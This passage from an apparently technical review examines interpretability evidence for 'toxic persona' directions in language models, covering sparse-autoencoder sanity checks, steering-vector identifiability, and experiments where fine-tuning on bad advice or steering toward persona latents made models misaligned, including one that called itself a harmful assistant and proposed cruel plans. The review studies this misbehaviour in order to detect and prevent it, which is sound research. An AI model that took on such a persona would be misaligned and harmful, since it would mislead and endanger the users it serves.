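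Heap and colleagues object to using average explanation scores as proof, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and they cite an earlier study of one-layer language models in which the scores differed between the two. But on Pythia-1B, the scores were also insensitive to reconstruction quality. An SAE with one thirty-second as many latents and k = 4 reconstructed the activations much less well than the standard SAE, yet its explanations scored about the same.

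Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control that measured seed stability. They trained SAEs with several seeds on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and compared them with SAEs for the trained model. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, a large share of the trained model's latents were stable, but that share collapsed for the random model. The random model's latents could still get high explanation scores. They may be readable yet unstable because the SAE had fewer latents (16,384) than GPT-2 has tokens (about 50,000), so each run may have grouped the tokens differently.

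Explanation scores have some value, because within the trained GPT-2 a perfect score was about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. But high scores may be easy to reach. Gerasimov and colleagues describe testing each latent on 14 passages, 12 chosen because they activate it and two chosen at random. If that description is right, a judge that always predicted activation would score about 86%.

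### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test the evidence is to keep the trained model but prevent the SAE from learning properly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this on Gemma 2 2B in three ways. One SAE had fixed random decoder directions and learned only the encoder. Another had a fixed random encoder and learned only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen," each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

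The researchers tested explanations in the usual way. For probing, they measured how well a few latents identified known concepts, such as the sentiment of a review. For causal editing, they swapped latent values between two inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still had Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, where guessing would give 0.5 on probing:

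| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanations for the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. One readable latent in these SAEs was for words that express kindness and other good traits in people.

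According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this somewhat overstates their performance. The figures for probing (0.69) and editing (0.73) come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. In 30 comparisons across two models, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times. The random directions in the table also contained some information, because the researchers drew them to match the spread of real activations.

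The soft-frozen SAE can still change its directions substantially during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. The researchers also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves a component of 0.31. Probing then fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so the SAE kept a good part of its performance even when its directions could change much less.

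The tests may also be too insensitive to show the difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the suite that supplied several of these measures. Two of its metrics, neither of which is in the table, failed so badly that Chanin advises against using them. The others were also noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than expected. A random SAE could therefore score close to a trained one even if the trained one had much better features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws a similar conclusion and presents its results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

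On synthetic data the true features are known, so a weak benchmark can't explain an SAE's failure to recover them. In the version where features differed widely in frequency, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three 7% to 9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. Features appeared in anywhere from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in a hundred, and the most common 9% account for about 59% of all activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well while missing nearly every rare feature. A toxic character is presumably rare in ordinary text, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary captures it well.

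### What an explanation can support

These controls weaken some persona labels more than others. A label based only on a language model's plausible explanation has little support, since language models also produce plausible explanations for latents in random networks. The label of latent #10 has better support. The latent responds to the character of whole passages, unlike the single-token latents that Heap and colleagues found in random models. It also separated persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks in a labelled test, after the team had selected it on other grounds.

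But all of this evidence concerns the encoder. In the SAE whose random decoder directions were fixed before training, the encoder still learned when each latent should fire, and the latents identified concepts nearly as well as normal ones. A good description of latent #10 therefore doesn't show that its decoder direction is right. Steering does test that direction, because it uses the decoder and not the encoder.

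### Why steering cannot single out one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors must steer a model in the same way. Let h be the activation at the layer where we steer, v the steering vector and α its strength. The model's output o is a list of scores (logits), one for each possible next token. For a small push,

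o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each coordinate of h changes slightly. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on any output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Since we can multiply v₀ by any number, there are infinitely many such vectors.

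The toy model at the beginning of this report had three coordinates, for toxicity, sarcasm and quotation marks, and its later layers used only the first. Steering along (1, 0, 0) and along (1, 0, 2) would make its replies equally harmful, although the cosine similarity of the two directions is only 0.45. We could not determine from steering experiments which of them the SAE should have found.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to a language model only if a suitable v₀ exists. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 output scores and 4,096 coordinates, so J has far more rows than columns and its null space could contain only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank of J is low, but they measured the spread of activations over 200 prompts. In Llama they found noticeable variation in only about 60 dimensions. This shows where activations lie, but not what later layers respond to,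 and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link. If they used one activation per prompt, as their notation suggests, 200 prompts could have revealed at most 200 dimensions.

J also changes from prompt to prompt, but the proof treats it as fixed. For v and v + v₀ to be interchangeable in general, v₀ must lie in the null space for every prompt. Strong steering is a further problem because models such as Llama rescale each activation by its overall size before processing it, so a very large v₀ would shrink everything else in the vector even if a small one did nothing.

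We can make a simpler argument without a null space if we judge steering by one score, such as misalignment, and treat it as a smooth function of the activation. To first order, steering changes the score by αg · v, where g is the score's gradient. Adding any v₀ at right angles to g to the steering vector v doesn't affect this change, and in 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent directions to choose from. Measuring more scores narrows the choice, but 44 questions with two scores each, say misalignment and incoherence, impose at most 88 conditions and leave at least 4,008 dimensions free. This first-order approximation may not hold for the strong pushes used in persona steering, but it suggests that a behavioural test with a few scores can't determine a direction uniquely.

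### Testing whether altered vectors work equally well

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness by subtracting average activations on contrasting prompts. They added a random vector of length one at right angles to v and had classifiers score the traits in the resulting answers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent. Cohen's d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen over ten random vectors per trait.

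A small difference is informative only if v has a large effect. Suppose that unsteered answers have an average politeness score of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If v raises the average to 0.62, a vector that does nothing differs from v by only d = 0.1 and passes as equivalent. If v raises it to 0.90, the same vector would differ by 1.5, so a result below 0.2 would be strong evidence of equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they show this only as curves and give no effect size for v against no steering. They also don't report the length of v. If v was much longer than one, adding a vector of length one hardly changed it.

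Another of their tests suggests that some of the vectors had very little effect. They compared v with a vector from a different method, the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the difference in effect was below 0.27 for every trait in both models. They regard the pair at −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, as the most striking case of equivalence. A principal component has no natural sign, so the method could equally well have returned the opposite vector. If the component had the same strong effect as v, the opposite vector would have the opposite effect, and the signs would have had to come out right by luck in all ten comparisons. The sign wouldn't matter if neither vector moved the scores much.

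Some results with random vectors also exceeded the researchers' own threshold. When they tried 50 random vectors for each trait, the average effect size (d) was between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of ten cases. In a test with several kinds of prompt, the average reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but d already divides by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores should tend to make it smaller.

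The most direct test of the theory used the output scores, and this time the added vector was as long as v. If it lay in the null space, adding it would leave the outputs unchanged. In Llama it moved them 54% to 84% as much as v did, and in Qwen 85% to 105%. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress instead that replacing v with a random vector moved the outputs even more. Geometry alone predicts this, because adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v with one moves it by √2 times that length. If the outputs responded equally to every direction, the change from adding the vector would be 0.71 times the change from replacing v, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73 times.

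Random perpendicular vectors change what the model writes, though perhaps not how formal or polite it is. The experiments do not establish that very different vectors steer equally well, because they never show that the original vectors clearly affected the traits. The simpler argument about a single score does not depend on these experiments.

### Steering persona latents in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* provides the missing comparison with no steering, in experiments on persona latents. The team fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and made aligned counterparts using good answers from the same fields. They then compared the two versions by model diffing, read the explanations of the top 200 latents for each field, and picked about 30 per model that suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery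 or similar traits.

They steered the aligned models towards each candidate at several strengths. For every run, GPT-4o-mini graded 240 answers (30 to each of eight questions) for alignment and coherence. The team kept the strength that produced the largest number of misaligned answers while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, the same limit OpenAI had used for GPT-4o. Without steering, the aligned models gave almost no misaligned answers.

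| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates steered | 29 | 39 | 33 | 25 |
| Candidates that caused misalignment | 9 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Misaligned answers, best latent | 62% | 35% | 25% | 16% |
| Misaligned answers, harmful fine-tuning | up to 35% | up to 28% | up to 27% | up to 27% |
| Average over all candidates | not reported | 4.63% | 2.22% | 3.28% |
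| Average over 50 random latents | not reported | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.20% |

The 62% rate came from steering with latent #16410 in Gemma 3, which fires on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil character. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, though it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. Every other latent, and even harmful fine-tuning, produced a much lower rate.

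The baseline addresses the objection that any strong steering might disrupt a model's alignment. The team steered 50 random latents per model at several strengths. These came from the same top 200, so they had also become more active during harmful fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 and Llama, an average of 0.06% of answers were misaligned, or about seven in 12,000, even with each latent at its most effective strength. The published baseline leaves out Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result. Random latents seem unlikely to behave very differently there, but the 62% result has no control.

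All 126 candidate latents had suitable descriptions, but only 25, about one in five, caused misalignment when steered. A fitting description makes a steering effect more likely but doesn't guarantee one. How far a latent had risen during fine-tuning did not predict its effect. Some of the latents that caused misalignment had labels that hardly suggest a persona, such as propagandistic praise in Llama.

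The texts used to describe a latent can also be a poor guide to behaviour. For 23 of the effective latents, the team found the 1,000 web documents, out of a million, that activated each one most, and fine-tuned the model on them. The documents for #16410, for example, were full of dark villains. In 21 cases the latent became more active, as expected if the description was right, but the models' outputs tended to resemble web pages instead of misaligned answers. A persona latent can therefore become more active because of the kind of text a model was trained on, without the model showing the behaviour that steering with the latent produces.

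### One effective direction among many

These experiments show that a few directions in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen have a specific effect that most comparable directions lack. This finding is about the models and doesn't depend on whether another SAE would return the same latents. OpenAI's steering results for latent #10 support a similar claim about GPT-4o.

Readable explanations and steering effects do not show that any of these directions is the only one with its effect. Nine different latents in the same dictionary made Gemma 3 misaligned. The three strongest in Gemma 2 led to different kinds of misbehaviour on the same question, from delusions of grandeur to rigid views on gender roles, but a misalignment score does not distinguish between them. The random baseline compares each effective latent with unrelated ones, not with altered versions of its own direction. If a retrained SAE contained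 a latent at 45 degrees to #16410, and the part of it perpendicular to #16410 had no effect on alignment, steering 1.4 times as strongly with the new latent would have the same effect on alignment.

Successful steering also does not show that the model uses the direction on its own. The team tested this in part by steering the misaligned models away from the latents that had caused misalignment. They found that steering away from the latent that best produces a behaviour is not always the best way to remove it. If harmful fine-tuning worked mainly by strengthening #16410, steering away from that latent should have reduced misaligned answers the most. It reduced them from 35% to 5% in the model trained on medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on legal advice. Steering away from another latent, which responds to science fiction about artificial intelligence and space colonies,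 reduced the two rates to 4% and 9%, although steering towards it had caused only 4% misaligned answers in the aligned model.

Latents with little connection to a villain also worked. In Gemma 2, steering towards a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 1.25%. The team reports no random baseline for steering that reduces misalignment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is specific to the latents they chose. Almost any disturbance of the right size might weaken behavior learned in one short round of fine-tuning.

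## Whether other methods and models find the same personas

The evidence on persona features so far comes from directions found by SAEs. If a different method independently found the same direction, that would be stronger evidence that the direction is in the model and not an artifact of the SAE, especially if the two methods share little. If two teams search the same dictionary, their agreement tests how they select latents, not the dictionary itself. Agreement is stronger evidence if they use different dictionaries, and stronger still if one team uses no dictionary or studies another model.

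The cosine similarity between a direction in Llama and a direction in Gemma is meaningless, because the two models' activations have unrelated coordinates. To compare personas across models, researchers have to use labels, behaviour, or the way several personas are arranged relative to one another.

### Two searches of the same dictionaries

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* used existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers who trained those SAEs had already searched them for misaligned personas in 2025. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and identified ten latents in each. One of the Llama latents fires on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and one of the Qwen latents fires on fictional villains such as Sauron. Setting all ten to zero made misaligned answers less common but did not eliminate them.

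The earlier team measured how fine-tuning had changed the average activation at the last token before the model's answer, then ranked latents by how similar their decoder directions were to that change. The later team ranked them using model diffing, which relies on the encoder. The two rankings can differ because an activation can move along a latent's direction without making the latent fire.

Even so, three of the four Llama latents that caused misalignment in the later study were on the earlier list. They include #130649, which is the strongest, and #16205, which responds to psychological manipulation. In Qwen, the overlap was one latent out of five.

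Both teams looked for latents whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery, and the later team followed the earlier one in this. Matches were therefore more likely than if both had drawn at random from the 131,072 latents in the Llama dictionary, when even one match would have been very unlikely. If all ten of the earlier Llama latents were among the 33 that the later team steered, four latents drawn at random from those 33 would include at least three of the ten about 7% of the time. For Qwen, the same assumption predicts two matches out of five, and the team found one. The overlap could therefore come largely from a shared idea of what a misaligned persona looks like, and it doesn't show whether a retrained SAE would contain the same latents.

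### New dictionaries for the same model

The earlier team trained three more SAEs on the same Llama layer, using different mixtures of text. SAEs trained on pre-training documents seemed to yield far fewer latents related to misalignment than SAEs trained on chats. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that the choice of text affects which persona latents an SAE finds. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o SAE on pre-training documents, so an SAE trained on conversations might have split the toxic persona into different latents.

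Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, searched Llama 3.1 8B with a different SAE, from the interpretability company Goodfire. This SAE has about 131,000 latents and covers layer 20, whereas the other two studies' main Llama results come from layer 11. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and kept the best 20 latents that could both induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the fine-tuned one. Because the layers differ, the directions of these latents can't be matched directly with those from the earlier studies. But the study does show that a second, separately trained SAE for Llama also contains latents that can induce and repair misalignment.

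A more distant relative of the SAE also found something its makers call a toxic persona. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, here a model before and after fine-tuning. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for each model:

x̂(before) = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ  and  x̂(after) = z₁d₁′ + … + zₘdₘ′

If dᵢ′ is much longer than dᵢ, latent i mainly describes the fine-tuned model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves 80% of the latents for differences between the models and adds a loss term for predicting those differences.

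The researchers then examined only the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. This gave them much less room to choose a latent by its label than if they had searched through hundreds of candidates. In a misaligned model, latent #14016 responded most strongly to words about seduction, role-play, manipulation and risky investments such as cryptocurrency. The investment words may come from the fine-tuning data. The researchers repeated the work with a dictionary more than six times as large and got comparable performance.

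The direction itself was not very similar to those found by other methods. Kassem and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.171 and 0.175 with persona directions, compared with nearly 0.4 in earlier work. A similarity of 0.17 is about ten times what is typical for two random directions, so the agreement is not due to chance. But the two directions share only about 3% of their squared length, and they would count as different features in every seed test.

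Their explanation is that the latent merges several behaviours. If it were an equal blend of four perpendicular parts, one of them the persona direction, its similarity to that direction would still be 0.5. If only the latent is a blend, it must therefore have many parts to explain the result. If both directions were equal blends of six perpendicular parts and shared one part, the similarity would be 1/6, or 0.17. So "toxic persona" may be a name for two different mixtures that happen to overlap.

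### The same categories in four models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* also compared Llama and Qwen with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The SAEs for both Gemma models came from Google DeepMind, so the comparison changed the model, the SAE and who trained it. The paper grouped the 200 latents that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most according to their explanations. In every model, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity had fallen. OpenAI found a similar pattern in GPT-4o.

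This is stronger evidence of a common structure than the overlap in Llama, but it depends on categories assigned by hand, and most of the 400 latents in each model fit none of them. A list of 200 is also long enough for some categories to turn up by chance. If 2% of a dictionary's latents had explanations mentioning sarcasm or mockery, a random sample of 200 would contain at least one of them 98% of the time. A fairer test would have someone sort a mix of latents that rose and latents that did not, without knowing which were which. The share of sarcasm latents should then be clearly higher among those that rose.

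Another experiment compared two models without relying on labels. The team collected the web documents that most activated latent #16410 in Gemma 3, the jailbreak persona, and had GPT-4o-mini use them as inspiration for 1,000 questions and harmful answers. It did the same for latent #61656 in Gemma 2. Then it fine-tuned each model on both sets. These are the shares of misaligned answers at the same learning rate:

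| Source of the training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own latent | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| the other model's latent | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Text chosen with one model's dictionary affected the other model more than text based on random documents did. But stories of villains and domination could push both models towards misalignment even if the two models represented villains quite differently. The experiment shows that the two latents respond to text with similar effects, but not that the models share a feature.

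### Directions found without a dictionary

The simplest way to find a persona direction is to take the difference between a model's average activations on contrasting prompts, which doesn't require an SAE. The "persona vectors" that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 are computed this way, like the steering vectors for politeness and sentiment. The method has no random starting weights, dictionary size or sparsity level, so repeating it gives the same vector apart from sampling noise. But the researcher has to choose the prompts and decide in advance that "evil" is one trait. The method then gives exactly one vector for that trait, however many features the model uses to represent it.

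Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned separately into misalignment shift in nearly the same direction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. An index of how far their activations shifted in a common direction was 0.90, against 0.11 for random changes of matched size and form. The common shift therefore comes from how this model responds to bad advice, not from an SAE.

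But any sum of directions is itself a direction. Suppose fine-tuning on any kind of bad advice strengthens a toxic feature by 3 units and a sarcastic one by 2, and weakens an assistant feature by 4. All the fine-tuned models would then move the same way, and an analysis of the total change would find one direction even though three features changed. This convergence shows that the mixture is stable, but not that it is a single persona.

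In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. For every role a model played well enough, the team averaged the activations over its answers to get a role vector. The team then computed the principal components of these vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them.

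Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the first component separated roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, from fantastical ones such as bard and ghost. To compare models with different coordinates, the researchers recorded how similar each role vector was to a component and correlated these similarities between models:

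| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| first | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| third | 0.56 | near zero |

The component that distinguishes the assistant from other characters is very similar across the models, but the other components are much less similar. None of them is a toxic persona, so the best evidence for a persona direction shared by several models concerns the assistant. Gemma's base model gave nearly the same components when it processed the chat model's answers, which suggests that the arrangement of characters dates from pre-training.

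Principal components are identifiable, up to sign, as long as no two have equal variance. But this relies on the convention of ordering them by variance, which depends on the list of roles. If the list had included fifty kinds of villain, a villain direction might well have come second. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis itself differently, by subtracting the average role vector from the ordinary assistant's average activation. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in every model. That is good agreement for two rules applied to the same data, but it allows an angle of up to 45 degrees between the two directions.

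The assistant latent in GPT-4o, #-1, behaves much like this axis. When OpenAI steered the model away from it, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". When they steered towards it, GPT-5 described them as clear and practical advice. Steering the three open models far from the assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis often made them sound mystical and theatrical. The two studies used different models and extraction methods, which makes this one of the better cases of independent agreement on a persona. However, they agree only about behaviour, and the GPT-4o dictionary also split the assistant across several latents. Of the ten latents that best realigned misaligned models, seven concerned answers, explanations or advice.

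### A subspace shared by four fields

Nadaf looked for a subspace instead of a single direction, before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B first wrote answers under a neutral prompt. It then processed each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The answer's words were the same both times, so any difference in their activations had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four fields, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences.

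To compare two such subspaces, let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. Their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / 4

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces from different fields had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times as much.

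The result is weaker than the ratio suggests. An overlap of 0.513 means that about half of one field's subspace lies within another's. Random subspaces are also a very easy baseline to beat. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf built in the same way, overlapped between fields at 0.801, or about 1,000 times the random level. Even the common persona subspace and the common style subspace, which Nadaf treats as distinct, overlapped at 0.182, more than 100 times the random level for their size. About 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, which is the more useful finding. Part of the agreement between fields may also come from the prompts, if similar words for recklessness and caution had similar effects in every field.

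The interventions provide stronger evidence. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share from 0% to 45.4% as the strength of the addition increased, and nearly all answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

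This subspace overlaps considerably with the assistant axis, with an average cosine of 0.565, compared with about 0.03 for a random subspace of similar size. But it contains more than the assistant axis. When Nadaf took the assistant direction out of the subspace and repeated the experiment, removing what was left still reduced misalignment to 0%.

Removing the subspace also stopped the fine-tuned model from giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The removal may therefore have destroyed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than a specific source of misalignment. The random control is also weaker than it looks. A random subspace usually carries very little of an activation, so removing it disturbs the model less than removing directions the model uses heavily. Nadaf did not run a control that removed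 other directions the model uses as heavily.

When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, as the model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to develop under this kind of training, but much of the finished behaviour may depend on something else. These results come from one model, but Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same operation also reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen2.5.

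### How many latents must be constrained

If one persona latent were responsible for misalignment, preventing it from becoming more active during fine-tuning should be enough. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested a version of this idea with their 20 Llama latents. On each training token they compared the latents' activations in the model being trained with those in a frozen copy of the original, and added the penalty

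λ · [ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zⱼ⁰ − zⱼ)² ]

Here z⁰ is the activation in the frozen copy. The first sum covers latents that rise with misalignment, and the second covers latents that fall. The penalty, scaled by λ, is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to new test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same 20 latents, which were found using financial advice, also reduced misalignment when the training data came from other fields. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six fields, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the model lost little of the trained behaviour. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect. Penalising the 20 that had risen or fallen most, without a steering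 test to select them, reduced misalignment only partly.

As the researchers increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. Penalising only the three latents added just before the drop had a weak effect, which is evidence against any single latent being the cause.

A single direction could produce results much like those of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, so their results don't show that misalignment has 13 dimensions. Suppose the model has one toxic direction, s, and the dictionary has split it across 13 latents for different settings, each combining s with something else. Fine-tuning could then strengthen s through any of the 13 that weren't penalised. Penalising ten would leave three available, penalising only the last three would leave ten, and penalising all 13 would block this route. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could check this by measuring how much the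 20 decoder directions have in common.

Misalignment came back with longer training. A model trained for two passes over the data with a fairly strong penalty gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, even though the penalty's value stayed close to zero, meaning the 20 latents were still suppressed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then replaced the model's whole layer-20 activation with that of the original model on every token it generated, and no misaligned answers remained. The harmful signal therefore passed through that layer, but outside the 20 latents. A new search found 20 other latents in the layer that could steer misalignment, about 60% as effectively as the first set. Penalising a larger set of 100 latents, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower but did not rule out its return.

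Chen and colleagues seem to have run into the same problem with persona vectors. According to Nadaf, when they penalised movement along a trait's vector during training, the model began to express the trait along other directions. By contrast, completely removing Nadaf's subspace still prevented misalignment after a second pass. This favours a subspace over a list of latents, but the comparison is loose because the models and data were different, a penalty is milder than removal, and only the removal eliminated the trained behaviour.

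### One direction, several features or a subspace

The main evidence for a single persona direction comes from steering. Steering with latent #16410 alone made Gemma 3 more misaligned than harmful fine-tuning did, and steering with latent #-1 alone realigned every misaligned version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuned models also shift in a common direction, which is consistent with a single persona direction. But steering along a direction can strongly change a model's behavior even if fine-tuning doesn't act through that direction, and the common shift could be a sum of several directions.

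A set of separate features explains more of the results. Different latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour, and misalignment can return while 20 of them stay inactive. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalising only the latents whose activation rises, or only those whose activation falls, worked less well than penalising both, which would be surprising if everything depended on one toxic latent. In GPT-4o, many of the latents whose activation fell could repair misalignment but hardly cause it, so they are unlikely to be just the toxic direction in reverse.

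A persona subspace is the easiest of the three to defend, partly because it is a weaker claim. Any four independent directions in a four-dimensional subspace span it, whether or not they are real features, so Nadaf's experiments can't show whether the subspace contains preferred directions. They also don't show how many dimensions it has, because Nadaf chose to keep four for each field. Still, methods that don't use an SAE support a persona region of limited size in several models, while the only reported similarities between a toxic persona latent and other persona directions are low. On present evidence, it is safer to claim that toxic and reckless characters occupy a small region of a model's activation space than that any particular latent is the toxic persona.

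Researchers could compare the three readings in one open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B. They would extract Nadaf's subspace and a few persona vectors at one layer, train SAEs there with several seeds, and measure how much of each persona latent's direction lies inside the subspace. A high share in every run would link the latents to the subspace, and the angles within it would then help distinguish the three readings. If there is one persona direction, the latents and vectors should all point nearly the same way, and the rest of the subspace should have little effect on misalignment once that direction is removed. If there are several separate features, each run should find the same few directions, and steering halfway between two of them should blend two recognisable kinds of misbehaviour. If there are no preferred directions, the latents should sit at different angles in each run, and the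 model's behaviour should change gradually as the steering direction rotates.

The comparison would need a better control than a random subspace. During fine-tuning, the researchers could remove other directions that carry as much of the model's activity as the persona subspace, such as directions found by contrasting formal and casual writing. They should also test whether the model can still write a convincing villain on request. If removing the persona subspace prevents misalignment but leaves that ability intact, the subspace contains something more specific than the capacity to represent bad characters.

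## Training methods that make features more reproducible

Several dictionaries often score almost equally well on the usual training objective, so researchers have tried to make runs agree by restricting where the directions may point, ordering the latents, coupling the encoder to the decoder, or combining the results of several runs. Their experiments concern features in general, and none tracked a persona feature across runs.

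### Directions built from data points

An ordinary SAE can point a decoder direction anywhere, even into a region where no activation lies. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, removed most of this freedom. They sorted the activations of image models into 32,000 clusters and built every direction from the cluster centres c₁, c₂ and so on:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + rᵢ

Each direction is a weighted average of typical activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one, plus a correction rᵢ whose length has a fixed limit. On the image model DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK. The variance explained was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

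Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a different reason for the agreement. The clustering returns the same centres every time, and the software begins training with each direction equal to one centre. The dictionaries of two archetypal runs are therefore identical before training begins, while the ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random directions. To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung also started an ordinary TopK SAE from the cluster centres:

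| SAE | Agreement, DINOv2 | Variance explained | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

The shared start accounts for all of the improvement, and the archetypal constraint makes the improvement smaller. The constraint also greatly lowers accuracy on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

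Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, or agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points grow more alike. In a longer experiment on Pythia, they started both archetypal and ordinary SAEs from random initializations. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average similarity between nearest neighbours had risen from about 0.12 to 0.65 for archetypal SAEs, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.83.

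Brzozowski and Chung also found a fault in the measurement. Activations often share a large average component, which makes all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction. The average similarity between two different centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and it fell to almost zero when they subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

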